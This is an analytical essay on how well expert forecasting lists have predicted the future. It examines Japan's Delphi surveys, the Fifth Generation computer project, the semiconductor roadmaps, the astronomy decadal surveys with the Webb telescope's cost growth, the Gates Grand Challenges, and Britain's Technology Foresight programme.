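Japan has used the Delphi method more persistently than any other country. Its Science and Technology Agency adopted the method from the United States when Japanese industry was still catching up, and wanted to give companies a shared view of where technology was going. Cuhls (2016) notes in *Shaping the Future*, a history of the surveys, that most other countries lost interest in forecasting after the oil crisis of the 1970s, which their forecasters had failed to foresee. Japan continued its surveys, and the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a government body, has run them since the fifth.

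Expert committees write the topics, each a short statement such as "development of an HIV vaccine". Respondents then rate each topic's importance and say when they expect it to happen, usually over two rounds. The table shows how the surveys have grown. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) gives the figures for the first five, and *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* (Yokoo and Koshiba, 2016) gives those for the tenth. The last two rows draw on NISTEP's preliminary results for the eleventh survey (2019), its 2024 call for respondents to the twelfth, and *Coexistence Beyond Boundaries* (Koiwai, 2026), a Japanese article on the twelfth survey's final report.

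| Survey | Published | Looked ahead to | Topics | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1971 | 2000 | 644 | 2,482 |
| 2nd | 1977 | 2005 | 656 | 1,316 |
| 3rd | 1982 | 2010 | 800 | 1,727 |
| 4th | 1987 | 2015 | 1,071 | 2,007 |
| 5th | 1992 | 2020 | 1,149 | 2,385 |
| 10th | 2015 | 2050 | 932 | 4,309, then 1,933 |
| 11th | 2019 | 2050 | 702 | 6,697, then 5,352 |
| 12th | 2025 | 2055 | about 836 | more than 4,700 |

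A survey with thousands of respondents can still get few answers on each topic. In the tenth survey, the average topic had 64 answers in the first round and 29 in the second, and topics about services had only 14. Around 60% of the answers came from people who rated their own expertise on the topic as low.

### What the 70% figure measures

For the ninth survey, published in 2010, NISTEP had twelve expert panels look back at the topics of the first five. They rated each topic as fully realised, partly realised or not realised. A topic counted as partly realised if some of its content had come about, or if it had come about from some points of view but not others. Yokoo reports that about 70% of the topics were at least partly realised. Cuhls gives 69%, 68%, 73% and 66% for the first four surveys.

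A follow-up by the organisation that helped to run the surveys looks less flattering. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* set out how each survey stood a little under twenty years after publication:

| Survey | Judged in | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 2nd | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
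| 3rd | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 4th | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 5th | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The generous rate was 64% for the first survey and 68% for the fifth, while the strict rate fell by almost two-thirds. Partial successes made up a growing share of the generous rate, which kept it from falling.

That does not prove the experts got worse, because the topics also changed. The Institute points out that later surveys had more topics about understanding something or about a technology coming into wide use. Topics about wide use rose from 19% to 27% of the total. They depend on social conditions and are hard to judge, so graders often settle for "partly". The Institute's data suggest that the organisers also came to ask about harder and more distant things, which may matter more. Respondents expected about 24% of the topics in the first survey fairly soon, compared with under 2%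 in the fifth. Many of the more distant topics were not yet due after twenty years of a thirty-year horizon.

The panels also gave partial credit easily. Yokoo lists thirteen topics from the fifth survey that arrived more than five years early, and the panels had marked all of them "partly realised". One was artificial intelligence that imitates the brain's process of thought, which respondents had expected in 2017 and the panel considered partly achieved by the end of 2009. Another was space tourism around the Earth; by then, a handful of very rich people had bought seats on Russian spacecraft.

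The 70% measures only whether a topic happened, because the panels did not compare expected with actual years. Yokoo explains that it is often hard to say exactly when something came about. The dates seem to have been unreliable in some fields. In the life sciences, respondents to the fifth survey placed 46 topics after 2010, and the panels found 29 of them (63%) at least partly realised before 2010 began. The rate for the whole survey, including all the topics expected by then, was only slightly higher, at 68%. In energy and in space, only one or two of the topics placed after 2010 arrived early.

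The importance ratings did not separate successes from failures very well either. On a scale to 100, topics that later came about in full had averaged 65.5, and topics that failed had averaged 61.6. This is only partly a criticism of the ratings, since a problem may be important partly because it is difficult. But a high place on one of these lists was only weak evidence that a solution was coming.

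Cuhls, whose institute in Germany worked with NISTEP on the fifth and sixth surveys, thinks that counting realisations is the wrong test. If a government stops supporting a technology because of a forecast, the forecast has been useful but will score as a failure. A forecast can also lead a government to support a technology, and her best example is the fax machine, which had been on Ogburn's list in 1937. In 1972, after the first survey, Japanese ministries gave companies a clear signal to bet on it, and Japan went on to dominate the business. If the survey did influence the ministries, that success is weaker evidence of the respondents' foresight, and the same could be true of other items in the 70%. By the time of the tenth survey, the surveys' influence was in doubt, because an official evaluation reported that policymakers did not know about them.

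### Why topics failed

The judging panels also gave reasons for each failure. Technical difficulty was the most common, and in medicine it explained more than three-quarters of the failures. Cost mattered most in energy, transport, construction, space and the sea. Social obstacles held up the disposal of high-level nuclear waste, forecast for 2009, and organ transplants at European and US rates, forecast for 2001. A few topics, such as programming computers by voice (forecast for 1996), failed because too few people wanted them.

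Preventing cancer from spreading is the clearest case of a technical failure. Experts kept rating it as a goal and kept moving the date:

| Survey | Expected date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd (1977) | 1993 | 16 |
| 3rd (1982) | 1999 or 2003 | 17 or 21 |
| 4th (1987) | 2002 or 2005 | 15 or 18 |
| 5th (1992) | 2007 or 2011 | 15 or 19 |
| 9th (2010) | 2023 for the technique, 2032 for patients | 13 and 22 |

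Some surveys have two dates because the organisers put the same topic to both the medical and the life science respondents, whose forecasts differed by three or four years. Over 33 years, respondents kept forecasting a date roughly fifteen to twenty years away. They seem to have meant "not soon, but within my career" more than they were estimating a date. Anyone who had seen the earlier forecasts could have discounted the later ones.

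The forecast for ISDN, a system for sending voice and data over digital telephone lines, failed for a different reason. The fifth survey's respondents expected an international ISDN network covering almost every country by 2004, but the internet and broadband made it unnecessary. Yokoo reports that rival technologies caused more failures in communications and electronics than elsewhere, and puts the figure at around 30% of failures in the fourth and fifth surveys.

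Whether this kind of prediction was scored as a miss depended on its wording. The third survey, in 1982, had also included an international data network covering almost every country, but it named no particular technology. Yokoo counts that topic as a success, along with a 1971 topic about worldwide booking of travel and hotels. The 1992 respondents were hardly more mistaken about what people would want than those of 1982, but their topic tied the prediction to a product that lost to alternatives.

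Researchers at HSE, a university in Moscow, scored Japan's transport forecasts and found something similar (*Evaluating Delphi survey accuracy in transportation*, 2026). One of them, Alexey Sukharev, suggests that many medium-term errors occur because it is hard to know which of several similar technologies will win commercially. His example is the success of battery cars over hydrogen ones.

### How a median hides a minority

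Experts made the opposite mistake with cloning, which they expected to come later than it did. In the sixth survey, they estimated when it would be possible to clone livestock from somatic cells (ordinary body cells rather than eggs or sperm). Their median answer was 2015. In February 1997, just after they had replied, Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep. She had been born in July 1996, so some respondents probably gave a date twenty years away for something that had already happened.

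Respondents in 1971 had done better, expecting a technique for producing laboratory animals from somatic cells by 2000. The two topics differ in their wording and in the animals concerned, but it is still odd that experts gave a worse answer after 26 more years of biological research. Yokoo suspects that people assume the life sciences advance slowly because their goals stay the same for decades.

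She also blames the method. Suppose 100 experts estimate when a breakthrough will happen. Ten of them, who know the laboratories involved, expect it within two years, and the other 90 give dates around 2015. The median is about 2015 whether those ten say 1998 or 2014, and the range covering the middle half of the answers excludes them too, so readers of the published result can't tell that a tenth of the panel expected the breakthrough so soon.

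In 1986, a few months before physicists discovered high-temperature superconductors, some respondents to a Japanese survey wrote that early progress was possible. Yokoo and Koshiba note that the summary of the majority's views could not reflect these comments. Gordon and Helmer had at least shown dissenters' reasons to the other respondents. In describing the much larger Japanese surveys, Yokoo mentions only summary results, from which dissenters can learn that they are in the minority but get no chance to argue their case.

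The second round explains little of this because its effect is modest. Yokoo and Koshiba compared the two rounds of the tenth survey. Among people who answered both times, 85% of the dates for a technical breakthrough stayed the same, 11% moved towards the most common answer and about 5% moved away from it. The range narrowed for half of the topics, and when the median date changed, it usually became two or three years later. Ratings of importance hardly changed. The choice of respondents mattered more, because the difference between people who dropped out after the first round and those who stayed was larger than the difference between the two rounds' results.

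Even the medians were less precise than they look in a table of results. In the first round, nearly two-thirds of them fell on exactly 2020 or 2025. Respondents were choosing between "about five years" and "about ten years".

For the tenth survey, NISTEP therefore based its main analysis on the first round, before respondents had seen each other's answers. This preserves more of the spread of opinion, but distinguishing an informed minority from an eccentric one would require the respondents' reasons or track records.

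### Artificial intelligence in the Japanese surveys

The surveys also contain nearly forty years of expert opinion about AI. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), two NISTEP researchers, searched some 10,000 Delphi survey topics for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and found 122 that matched.

| Survey | 4th (1987) | 5th (1992) | 6th (1997) | 7th (2001) | 8th (2005) | 9th (2010) | 10th (2015) | 11th (2019) | 12th (2025) |
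|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI topics | 13 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 29 | 44 |

Kishimoto and Tomizawa connect the two peaks with the AI booms that began around 1980 and 2010. Committees choose topics a few years before publication, so the lists followed each boom with a delay. The ninth survey had no AI topic by this count, and two years after it appeared, a neural network's victory in an image-recognition contest set off the present wave of progress. The count may slightly understate the survey's coverage of AI, because a keyword search misses topics, such as those on machine translation, that never use the term. Even so, committees seem to have added AI when it was already fashionable and dropped it when it was not, which made the lists a poor early warning.

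The earlier topics were often about a particular machine. Respondents in the 1980s and 1990s considered AI chips joined to living cells, secretarial workstations and a chip that understands emotions. They gave their highest importance scores to robots that work in space (90) and to safer take-off and landing (89). The 2015 list included an AI the size of a lunchbox and others that could join in a conversation, referee sports or teach languages. By 2019 the list included drafting legal documents and replacing secretaries.

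A single general system, the language model, can now do several of these jobs. In Kishimoto and Tomizawa's summary, none of the topics from 2015 or 2019 describes such a system. The committees foresaw many uses of generative AI but divided them among separate inventions. Anyone scoring those lists could fairly count several successes and one very large omission.

The twelfth survey, answered in 2024 after ChatGPT had become familiar, includes general-purpose AI at or above the level of an expert. That topic scored 79 for importance, and measures to deal with AI that surpasses humans scored 78. Stopping the spread of disinformation and support for policymaking each scored 85, and using AI to create jobs and halve working hours scored 86. The differences are small, and respondents may have marked a topic down because they thought it remote or vaguely worded rather than harmless.

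Ratings of importance can also change quickly with current events. In 2019 a light, portable sensor for detecting infections scored 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 2. When NISTEP repeated the question in 2021, during the pandemic, the sensor scored 1.44 and rose to sixth place. In the twelfth survey, none of the five highest-scoring topics was specifically about AI. According to Koiwai, they were recycling in battery production, managing urban floods, detecting failing river embankments, keeping intruders out of infrastructure and personal devices, and forecasting severe weather.

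## From 1982: roadmaps and challenges with budgets behind them

The respondents to Japan's Delphi surveys had no money to fund the developments they predicted. Other lists come from people who can fund the work, or who write for a sponsor that can. These lists have more influence than surveys, but their correct predictions are weaker evidence of foresight because the funding may have helped make them come true.

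### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1979 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) asked a committee under Tohru Moto-oka, a computer engineer at the University of Tokyo, what kind of computer the country should build for the 1990s. The committee proposed a "fifth generation" of machines that would reason from stored knowledge and eventually converse and translate. MITI agreed, and in 1982 it set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to run a ten-year project. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the investment at 54.15 billion yen, about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

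The committee chose logic programming, in which the programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. If the facts are that Anna is Ben's mother and Ben is Carl's father, and the rule is that a parent's mother is a grandmother, the computer deduces that Anna is Carl's grandmother. The plan called for a machine that could make between 100 million and 1 billion such inferences a second by spreading them over many processors. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* describes logical inference as the "kernel function" of future knowledge processing. Project researchers wrote in *Research and development* that logic programming could become "a new, unifying principle in computer science", and they planned both the hardware and the software around a single logic language. Ueda (2018), in *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency*, calls this the project's "central working hypothesis".

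ICOT and its partner companies built the machines, the largest with 512 processors, along with an operating system and trial applications for tasks such as legal reasoning. The *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, a favourable review, credits the parallel machine with 100 million inferences a second, the bottom of the target range, and the potential for more. But the machines could not hold a conversation, and hardly anyone outside the project wanted them.

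Ordinary hardware was the main reason. Commercial microprocessors became about 50% faster every year from the mid-1980s, because manufacturers sold them in huge numbers and could afford to keep redesigning them. At that rate, a specialized machine that starts five times as fast as an ordinary one loses its lead in four years. Better compilers also let ordinary chips run logic programs quickly. ICOT eventually accepted this. According to KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*, a two-year follow-on project from 1993 moved the original project's language onto standard Unix computers, and ICOT closed in March 1995.

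The managers revised the plan as they went, replacing Prolog, their original logic language, with one better suited to parallel machines and extending the last stage to four years. But they never reconsidered the choice of logic itself. Neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules, became popular again in 1986, with six years of the project left. MITI took them up only in its next ten-year programme, which began in 1992.

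Defenders of the project point to what it taught people. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the project for demonstrating "enormous gains" from parallel computing. The *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* rated the research as equal to the best in the world and listed the training of company researchers among the project's benefits. These evaluators knew the work well, but some were close to it. The *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) came from a specialist in parallel logic programming who had spent a year in Japan on a grant for visitors to ICOT. Someone with that background can judge the quality of the research but is badly placed to ask whether logic programming was the right choice.

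The training argument is true but weak, because 100 engineers would have learned a great deal on any well-funded computing project. As a training program, the project would have cost about $4 million per engineer, or somewhat less because companies rotated their staff. The argument about parallel computing is better, because today's AI does run on highly parallel chips, so the committee was right about that half of its bet. However, those chips grew out of video game graphics, and they do arithmetic for neural networks, not deductions from rules.

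### Semiconductor roadmaps

The chip industry that overtook ICOT's machines also wrote a list. In 1992 the US Semiconductor Industry Association held a workshop to agree on what chip-making would require over the next 15 years. *Introduction to Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia, 1997) describes the aim as shared performance targets, with milestones and a common path for research. Hundreds of scientists and engineers from companies, universities and government took part.

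The most important target was the width of the smallest feature on a chip, in microns (thousandths of a millimetre). The National Academies' *International Technology Roadmaps* gives the planned date for each width, which can be compared with the approximate year manufacturers reached it.

| Smallest feature (microns) | Date in the roadmap | Arrived about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1995 | 1995 |
| 0.25 | 1998 | 1997 |
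| 0.18 | 2001 | 1999 |
| 0.12 | 2004 | 2001 (as 0.13) |
| 0.10 | 2007 | 2004 (as 0.09) |

The industry met every target, and it met the later ones two or three years early. The roadmap also projected that the number of logic gates on a chip would rise from 300,000 in 1992 to 20 million in 2007. That is a doubling every two and a half years, slightly slower than the usual two-year version of Moore's law. The National Research Council's *21st Century Innovation Systems for Japan and the United States* (2009) reports that the pace quickened in the late 1990s.

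The roadmap had no fund of its own, but the people who wrote it worked for the companies that would spend the money. Robert Doering, the US delegate to the later international committee, came from the chip maker Texas Instruments, according to the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004). The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan gives a central role to SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip makers. The US government paid roughly $100 million a year, about half of SEMATECH's costs, until 1996.

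European and Asian companies joined in the late 1990s, and the document became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Issue of ITRS* says that the roadmap was fully revised in odd-numbered years until 2013. According to the Japanese industry association JEITA, work on the 1999 edition began with a central table of targets based on agreed trends. Specialist groups then worked out what each target would require in their field, and the table went back and forth until the groups' numbers were consistent. By default, a target's year was the one in which shipments of the product passed 10,000 units, a far clearer test than most lists offer. Revisions also changed dates that no longer looked right. The 1997 edition had put 0.13 microns in 2003, and the 1999 edition moved it to 2002.

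Such a roadmap can come true because people believe it. A chip maker cannot print smaller features until other firms supply the lenses, light sources, chemicals and inspection tools, each of which takes years to develop. Suppliers have to time this work well, because they have no customers if they are ready early and lose customers if they are late. With a published date, they all know when to be ready. Chip makers also know when their rivals plan to be ready, which gives them a reason to try to get there sooner. That would explain why the targets were met early. Intel had a particular interest in the roadmap because its plans depended on other firms' equipment, and its co-founder Gordon Moore helped set it up.

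One way to tell foresight from self-fulfilment is to check forecasts that the companies could not make true just by agreeing on them. The 2001 edition forecast that processors would run at nearly 29 gigahertz in 2016. The fastest ordinary ones ran at about 4, because faster chips overheated and designers had turned to putting several processors on one chip. The experts were also wrong about when their tools would fail. Hamilton, writing in the magazine *Computer*, reported that machines using 193-nanometre light would reach their physical limit as features approached 100 nanometres. Engineers went on using the same light for far smaller features by putting water between the lens and the chip and printing patterns in several passes. Its replacement, extreme ultraviolet light, entered mass production only in 2019, more than a decade later than early editions had forecast.

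So the roadmap's record on feature size mostly shows how well the industry coordinated. Coordination was the roadmap's purpose, and by that standard it may be the most successful list of its kind, although Moore's law had already held for more than 25 years without a roadmap. The last international edition appeared in 2016. By then only four companies were still making the most advanced chips, down from about twenty around 2000, and so few companies have less need of a public timetable. A successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, has continued with a broader scope.

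### How astronomers rank their own telescopes

About once a decade since the 1960s, the National Academies have appointed a committee of American astronomers to rank the telescopes and space missions the government should fund. Astronomers send in proposals, specialist panels compare them, and the main committee settles on one list, usually divided by project size. NASA and the National Science Foundation pay for the survey and try to follow it, and Congress takes it seriously because the whole profession has agreed on it in advance.

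The people who do the ranking will use the telescopes, and some hope to build them, so they are well placed to judge scientific value but poorly placed to judge cost. *NASA's Webb Space Telescope Mired By Budget Woes From the Start* reports that the 2001 survey ranked the James Webb Space Telescope first and estimated its cost at about $1 billion, and that a later review panel thought the project had been underpriced from its inception.

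| Year | Estimate | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | About $1 billion | Astronomers rank it first |
| 2008 | $5 billion | NASA formally commits to building it |
| 2010 | About $6.5 billion | An outside panel reviews the project |
| 2011 | $8.8 billion | NASA makes a new plan |
| 2021 | $9.7 billion | Launch, with early operations included |

The last figure, from Pow's *How Much Does the James Webb Telescope Cost?*, covers only NASA's share; Europe and Canada also contributed. Inflation explains little of the growth. US prices rose by about half between 2001 and 2021, so even if NASA had spent all the money in the final year, the real cost would have been more than six times the first estimate. The telescope also became smaller, with its mirror reduced from 8 metres across to 6.5. Even the 2011 estimate did not fully follow best practice, according to *James Webb Space Telescope* by GAO,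 the office that audits federal spending for Congress. PBS (2018) then reported a further delay that could push the cost above the $8.8 billion cap.

Astronomers have been delighted with Webb since it began work in 2022, so the 2001 committee was probably right about its value. But a ranking is a choice between projects, and the mistake left less money for the others. According to Aerospace America, NASA spent more on Webb in the 2013 financial year than on the rest of astrophysics combined. Alan Stern, a former head of science at NASA, said in *NASA's Space Telescope Cost Overruns May Imperil Other Projects* that the extra $1.5 billion requested in 2010 would virtually wipe out the plans in the newly published survey.

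Like Webb, two other missions on the 2001 list had low initial price estimates. SpaceNews reports that the survey priced LISA, a set of spacecraft to detect gravitational waves, at $250 million, and the X-ray telescope Constellation-X at $800 million. By 2010 LISA's price was $2.4 billion, and a larger X-ray telescope, planned with Europe and Japan, had replaced Constellation-X at $5 billion. Together with Webb, the missions had looked affordable at about $2 billion. The later prices total about $17 billion, although the new X-ray telescope was a different design and NASA would not have paid for all of it. Neither LISA nor the X-ray telescope has flown.

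Congress responded in 2008 by requiring independent reviews of the cost and technical readiness of NASA projects, as the National Academies' *The Space Science Decadal Surveys* (2015) explains. For the 2010 survey the Academies hired the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit engineering organisation, to carry out what they called a cost and technical evaluation. It works roughly like this:

- Each project team submits its design, schedule and price.
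- The evaluators compare the design with the history of similar spacecraft and make their own estimate, adding money for unproven technology and for the extra weight that spacecraft usually gain during development.
- They also rate the technical risk and the risk of delay. According to the National Academies' *The Cost, Risk, and Technical Readiness Evaluation Process*, past surveys had looked only at cost.
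- The committee spreads the costs over the decade and compares them with the budgets that the agencies might get. The National Research Council's *New Worlds, New Horizons in Astronomy and Astrophysics* (2010) says that it assumed 3% inflation a year and admits to considerable uncertainty about both sides of the comparison.

The evidence that this helps is encouraging but thin. The 2010 survey's first choice among large space missions, now called the Roman Space Telescope, had an independent estimate of $1.6 billion and a planned launch in 2020. By 2021 it had not launched, and its expected cost was about $4.3 billion. That is a large overrun, but it is 2.7 times the estimate, compared with nearly 10 times for Webb, although Behind the Black's *Astronomers release fantasy proposals for government telescopes in the 2020s*, a hostile blog post, treats it as a repeat of Webb. Much of the overrun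 came from decisions NASA made after the survey, which the evaluators could not have priced. NASA adopted a bigger mirror that a spy agency had given it and added an instrument for photographing planets.

The planetary scientists' 2011 survey, which used the same contractor, is a better case. The evaluators priced a proposed Mars rover at $3.5 billion, and the committee told NASA to build it only if the cost came down to $2.5 billion. The estimate arrived while engineers could still change the design cheaply. NASA redesigned the mission, and the rover, Perseverance, cost about $2.7 billion.

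The official assessments are favourable too. Battel, in *NRC Decadal Survey Implementation*, reports a positive response from the agencies, and a later review from the National Academies Press attributes positive results to the changes that NASA, Congress and the surveys made after Webb. Battel sat on the 2010 committee and the Academies run the surveys, so neither is neutral. Several things changed at once, so nobody can say how much the evaluation contributed.

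It has at least changed the cost estimates astronomers are willing to publish. The 2021 survey gave first priority to a large telescope for studying Earth-like planets, priced it at about $11 billion, and advised NASA to spend several years developing the technology before committing to build the telescope.

### Fourteen challenges in global health

Bill Gates promised $200 million for his foundation's Grand Challenges in Global Health in January 2003, before anyone had chosen the challenges. A board of 20 scientists and public health experts from 13 countries then had to identify them. Harold Varmus, a Nobel laureate who had run the US National Institutes of Health, chaired the board.

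*Grand Challenges in Global Health* (Varmus, Klausner, Zerhouni and colleagues, 2003) describes the process. In May the board invited ideas from scientists everywhere, and by late July it had 1,048 submissions from 75 countries. Its executive committee merged the best of the overlapping ones. At a two-day meeting in August, two or more members presented each candidate. The board made all its decisions by "oral consensus", in the kind of meeting that RAND had developed the Delphi method to avoid four decades earlier.

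The wording of the question shaped the answers more than the voting did. A grand challenge had to be "a specific scientific or technological innovation that would remove a critical barrier" to solving a health problem. This definition excluded open-ended research and general problems such as malnutrition or the lack of medical care. It favoured diseases whose causes scientists already understood, and the authors acknowledged that the list leaned heavily towards infections. Six of the 14 challenges concerned vaccines, including vaccines that need no refrigeration. Others called for ways to disable disease-carrying insects, a staple crop with a full range of nutrients, cures for latent infections, and cheap tests for use in clinics.

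Scientists sent in more than 1,500 project ideas, and in June 2005 the funders announced 43 grants. According to the Gates Foundation's *Grand Challenges in Global Health*, the foundation put up $450 million. Britain's Wellcome Trust added $27.1 million, and Canada's health research agency $4.5 million. Grants lasted up to five years, and Bill Gates seems to have expected results on about that schedule. In a 2010 interview carried by the Deccan Herald, he said he had once imagined "a bunch of thermostable vaccines by 2010", and the foundation was not even close. He estimated that up to two-thirds of the grants had not been renewed or might not be. He had thought some projects would be saving lives by then, and now expected that to take about ten more years.

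By the ten-year meeting of Grand Challenges in 2014, the Gates Foundation had spent $1 billion on the original programme and its successors, but no project had yet made a significant contribution to saving lives. "I was pretty naive about how long that process would take," Bill Gates told the audience, according to HeraldNet's *After 10 years, few payoffs from Bill Gates' 'Grand Challenges'*. In *How can philanthropy transform medicine?* (2014), he explained that clinical trials, approval, manufacturing and distribution had all been slower and harder than he expected.

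Some of the scientists working on heat-stable vaccines reached their technical goals. One team put tetanus vaccine proteins into a hardy bacterial spore, and another made a measles vaccine that could be stored as a dry powder. The foundation still dropped most of the work, because a clinic that needs a refrigerator for a dozen other vaccines gains little from one that doesn't need it. A grader would have to mark the challenge as at least partly achieved, even though this made almost no difference. David McCoy, a public health researcher in London, thinks the whole programme made a similar mistake by looking for new inventions when poor health systems were failing to deliver existing ones. The board's definition of a challenge had excluded his alternative, improving delivery, from the start.

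How many of the first projects succeeded depends on how success is defined. In 2014 the foundation thought that 20% were on track to have a real-world effect. A few months later Buchsbaum (2015), in *How Do We Measure The Impact of Grand Challenges*, gave 38%, but he included both projects that might lead to a product and projects that had produced an insight important to one. Gates had said in 2014 that he would be delighted if 20% of the initial projects were in use and saving lives within five years. That would be about nine projects, and nobody has published a count showing that nine met this standard.

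Varmus himself asked for a critical evaluation at the 2014 meeting. On whether the programme was a success, he said, "We don't know." McCoy told Sharma, a journalist at SciDev.Net, that there had been very little independent evaluation. The foundation's own 2015 retrospective covers only 14 of the 44 projects it counted.

The best later evidence concerns one grant. In 2005 the biologist Scott O'Neill received $7 million to infect mosquitoes with Wolbachia, a bacterium he hoped would kill them before they were old enough to pass on dengue fever. He then learned that it also stops the virus from multiplying inside the mosquito, which was more useful. In a trial in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, researchers released mosquitoes carrying Wolbachia in randomly chosen districts and tested people who came to clinics with a fever. The *Proceedings of the 7th Asia Dengue Summit, June 2024* reports that 2.3%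 of those from the treated districts had dengue (67 of 2,905), against 9.4% of those from the other districts (318 of 3,401). The trial put the reduction at 77%. The first results came out in 2020, so Gates's 2010 estimate of ten years was about right for his best project.

Dengue also fell in the Brazilian city of Niterói, where it was 89% lower after the releases than in the ten years before, according to *Long-Term Durability and Public Health Impact of City-Wide wMel Wolbachia Mosquito Releases*. That is only a before-and-after comparison, but during the record epidemic of 2024 the city's dengue rate was about a fifth of its state's. Releases had covered more than 16 million people by January 2026, according to the World Mosquito Program's *Impact* page. Buchsbaum had expected this project alone to save enough money to pay for every Grand Challenges grant. If it does, Grand Challenges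 was a good investment even though most of its projects failed.

The list's effect on what other people did is harder to measure. The Gates Foundation surveyed rejected applicants to its later small-grants scheme. Of those who replied, 43% said that the call had prompted a new idea, but only 8% had found money for it elsewhere. Applicants may flatter a funder they hope to approach again, so the 8% is probably the more reliable figure. The survey suggests that the challenges gave people ideas, but that they usually needed the foundation's money to pursue them.

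Like the chip makers, the foundation revised its approach, although less systematically. From 2008 it offered hundreds of $100,000 grants for a wider range of ideas, and it later added practical milestones and gave more of the money to scientists in poorer countries. It also changed its view of the problems. Gates (2023), in *Grand Challenges Annual Meeting 2023*, said that a nutrition challenge set today would probably focus on gut microbes rather than more nutritious crops.

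### What a budget changes

Projects on a priority list are more likely to go ahead when the list comes with funding. The Webb telescope and the dengue trials exist largely because a sponsor acted on a panel's advice, whereas the fourteen Grand Challenges for Engineering of 2008 had no budget, so the work depended on money from elsewhere. But when a place on the list brings funding, every team that wants one has a reason to underestimate how much its project will cost or how long it will take. If a committee compares benefit with cost, a team that halves its cost estimate doubles its project's apparent benefit per dollar, and nobody discovers the error until long after the committee has made its choices.

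This can happen even if everyone is honest. Suppose ten equally valuable telescopes would each cost $2 billion, and their teams' sincere estimates range from $1 billion to $3 billion, with an average of $2 billion. A committee that picks the best value will choose the telescope with the most optimistic estimate, $1 billion, and it will end up costing twice that. An outside evaluator who prices all ten by the same method, and who gains nothing from the choice, removes much of that error before the committee ranks them.

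## From 1989: national foresight, critical technology lists and experts rating their own fields

Nobody could price everything a country might research by a single method, as an outside evaluator can with ten telescopes. From the late 1980s, governments that wanted to direct research money tried consulting as many interested people as they could. In *Identifying emerging generic technologies at the national level*, Keenan attributes the popularity of national foresight programmes largely to their promise of finding widely useful new technologies and ranking them for funding.

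According to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Science Shaping the Future?* (1997), Britain wanted a ranking because it carried out only about 5% of the world's science and had to be selective. Ministers also wanted academics, companies and investors to talk to each other more. The idea still took a decade to win acceptance. *Review and Analysis of National Foresight* (Rader, 2003) traces it to 1984, when Ben Martin and John Irvine reviewed foreign foresight exercises for the government's science advisers. The advisers drew up a British plan in 1986, but the government dropped it after being advised that industry should do the job. When industry didn't, a 1993 White Paper revived the plan.

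### The British programme of 1994 and 1995

William Stewart, the government's chief scientific adviser, chaired a steering group that oversaw 15 panels. Each panel covered part of the economy, such as chemicals, transport or financial services. Its members had to work out how markets and society would change over the next 10 to 20 years, and which research would best serve those changes. The panels held workshops around the country and sent out a Delphi survey, which the Office of Science and Technology had made compulsory. About 10,000 people took part, and the panels reported in less than a year.

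Together the panels made more than 360 recommendations, but none would rank its own. This is understandable, since the members of a chemicals panel, for example, gain little by ranking their colleagues' work low. Many panels also urged the government to keep funding basic research across the widest possible range, although ministers had asked for help in choosing what to fund.

The steering group did the ranking instead. According to Times Higher Education, its members received a "voting paper" in March 1995 that named more than 20 widely applicable technologies, including optical technology and software engineering. The final report had 27 priority themes. The Royal Society's *Technology Foresight* (1995) praised the panels for refusing to rank and warned funders not to treat the steering group's order as definitive. The Society is Britain's national academy of science, so it had its own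 reasons to worry that unlisted subjects would lose funding.

It was harsher about the Delphi survey, which it called "largely worthless", and said its cost was out of proportion to what the panels learned from it. This was partly because the rushed timetable forced panels to draw conclusions before they had fully analysed their data. The questions also varied in quality. For example, anyone could later check when systems for reading continuous handwriting got more than 99% of words right, but "widespread use of intelligent road crossing to aid traffic flow" was too vague to grade.

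The Society had no complaint about the balance of interests on the panels. But it had heard enough anecdotes to conclude that some findings had been skewed to suit a particular organisation, though it did not say which.

### The money that followed

In May 1995 the minister responsible, David Hunt, announced the Foresight Challenge, a fund of £40 million in extra public money over three years, which industry was to match (Hansard, 1995). More than 500 groups applied in the first round and 24 got money. LINK, an older scheme for joint research by universities and companies, turned entirely to foresight priorities and started 15 new projects with £67.5 million of public funding over their lifetimes.

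The priorities clearly influenced how the government spent these sums. The Office of Science and Technology claimed much more influence than this, pointing out that a large proportion of the budgets of the research councils, which fund most academic projects in Britain, now related to foresight priorities. The Parliamentary Office thought this would probably have happened anyway, and that the programme had changed the councils' choices only slightly. The 27 themes were so broad (one was "materials") that a council could connect most of its existing work to the list without changing any of it.

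The programme had a stronger effect on subjects it left out. The Parliamentary Office found that absence from the priority lists appeared to be "a fatal handicap" for applicants in some areas, and gave the example of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules. In 2000 the United States launched a national nanotechnology programme worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year. An omission from an ordinary forecast matters only once somebody relies on it, but these funds were open only to subjects on the list, so British researchers were competing under priorities that panels had set in 1994.

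Nearly everyone agreed that the programme had brought academics and companies together. The value of this is hard to judge because the evidence comes mainly from participants. The Parliamentary Office also reported that the message was not reaching the boardrooms of large companies.

A second round began in 1999 without a Delphi survey. The organisers chose panel members more for breadth of view and energy than for expertise. The information technology panel reported in December 2000, at the end of the dot-com boom, and e-commerce drove many of its 11 main recommendations. Three years later Rader thought most of them were still valid but less urgent than their place on such a short list implied. The round ended early after a change of chief scientist.

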